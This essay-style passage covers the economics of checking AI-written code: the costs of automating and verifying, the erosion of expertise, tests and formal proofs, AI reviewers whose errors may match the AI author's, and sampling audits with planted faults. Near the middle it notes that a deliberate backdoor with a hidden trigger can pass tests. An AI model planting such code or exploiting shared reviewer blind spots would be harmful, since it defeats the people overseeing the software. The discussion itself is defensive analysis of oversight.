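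Applying the model to code review raises two further problems. The people in the model either do a task or hand it over, and never review anything. They also learn how good the work was from an outside evaluator, which a buyer may lack. The paper does consider people who overrate the AI, and finds that more of them end up dependent on it.

### When checking costs more than writing

A company may stop checking even if its programmers still can, simply because checking costs too much. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for each task:

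cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × time until errors appear ÷ experience

More computing power lowers the first cost, but the second depends on people. A compiler, which turns code into something a machine can run, reports some errors almost immediately, whereas a poor design may take years to cause trouble. Catalini and colleagues count that delay as a cost because somebody remains responsible for the result in the meantime.

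Experience lowers the cost of checking only if wages rise more slowly than checking speed. Suppose a junior programmer who earns $50 an hour needs four hours to find an error, so the check costs $200. A senior with four times the experience, who earns $120 an hour, finds it in one hour for $120. The senior would cost more than the junior at any wage above $200 an hour.

A company automates a task when AI costs less than a person, and has someone check the work when checking costs less than the company is willing to spend. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks AI can affordably do minus the share people can affordably check. If those shares are 60 and 45 per cent, the gap is 15 percentage points. The share of unchecked work can be larger, because AI may be unable to do some of the tasks people can check. If those tasks make up 10 of the 45 points, people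 can check only 35 of AI's 60, leaving 25 unchecked. The paper separately tracks the overlap between what AI can do and what people can check.

The authors expect the gap to widen as computing power grows, because human time is limited and experience may become scarcer. In their model, expertise comes from education combined with routine work or simulated practice. If education and practice carry equal weight, cutting practice by three quarters halves the supply of new expertise. Without any practice, education produces no new expertise. They cite falling demand for entry-level workers in jobs exposed to AI, which fits this account but does not show that today's reviewers have become less competent.

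The result assumes that people gain no expertise from checking AI's work. This assumption matters a great deal for programmers. But He and colleagues describe code review as a way to pass on knowledge as well as catch defects. If junior programmers can learn enough by reviewing code, the supply of experts need not run out. The two highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned by asking questions about finished code, but two people are too few to settle the matter.

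### Setting work aside for people

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that AI would do more efficiently, so that they keep their skill. Juniors would get tasks at the edge of their ability, with AI help that gradually decreases. Experts would have to explain their judgements or describe how the work might fail. The paper does not report a trial of this proposal.

Practising by hand could take only modest extra time. If AI halves the time a task takes, doing one task in ten by hand adds 10 per cent to the total. Whether one in ten is enough depends on how quickly skill fades. In the model of Anna and Ben, someone who always delegates 90 per cent ends up with a skill of 0.05 if D is 2, but 0.53 if D is 0.1. The right amount of practice could therefore vary widely, and a company would have to test its own staff to find it.

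The kind of practice matters too. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that programmers should sometimes try to fix their own errors before asking AI for help. Reviewers could practice by writing down what they think is wrong with a piece of code before seeing the AI's review.

### Tests and proofs

Much of the checking may not need a skilled reader. A programmer can write automated tests that run the code and compare the results with the right answers. A formal proof can establish that the code meets a stated requirement for every possible input. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a job into parts small enough to check in these ways before delegating any of it.

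For many tasks, a proof that the code meets a stated requirement is a better safeguard than a tired person scrolling through a thousand lines. But somebody has to state the right requirement. Suppose a shop asks for code that issues refunds, and a proof shows that no single refund can exceed the price of the purchase. The code may still issue two refunds if a customer clicks the button twice, and the proof would still be correct, because the requirement only limited the size of each refund.

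A non-programmer can see that a customer should get only one refund. But the shop needs someone who knows the business well enough to think of a customer clicking twice, and who can confirm that the formal requirement rules out a second refund. If the AI writes both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding, the code will pass. Tests can also miss a deliberate backdoor, since code with a hidden trigger works normally until someone activates the trigger.

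### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer can read every change and does not get bored. The main worry is that it will overlook the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. Catalini and colleagues build this into their model by making the AI's work drift from what people want much faster when another AI checks it. They assume the size of this penalty rather than measure it.

It is still unclear how far AI reviewers share the errors of AI authors, and the company that doubled its output provides only indirect evidence. It moved most of its review to AI and the share of reversals did not rise, which suggests that AI reviewers are not useless. But the study did not measure which faults they missed, and He and colleagues say that researchers have only begun to evaluate such reviewers.

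An extra reviewer is much more useful if it doesn't miss the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 100 of every 1,000 changes, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. A second, equally good reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first's would reduce that to four. If it misses exactly the same mistakes, all 20 still get through, even though the company has paid for a second review. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about relying on a few underlying models, which can all fail together.

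A buyer can measure the overlap by giving the same faulty code to an AI reviewer that uses the model that wrote the code, an AI reviewer from another company, and an experienced programmer. Bugs that reached customers make realistic test cases, but they are biased against the reviewer that originally missed them. Planted faults avoid that bias but may not resemble the mistakes AI makes, so it is worth using both.

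The company also needs to know how many faults get past all its checks. It could have its programmers closely examine 300 randomly chosen changes that no person had reviewed, mixed with 20 that each contain a planted fault. If they find 9 real faults and 12 of the planted ones, they are catching about 60 per cent, so the 300 changes probably contain about 15 real faults, though an estimate based on only 20 planted faults is rough. If they found only 4 of the planted faults, a low count of real faults would be no reason to trust the code.
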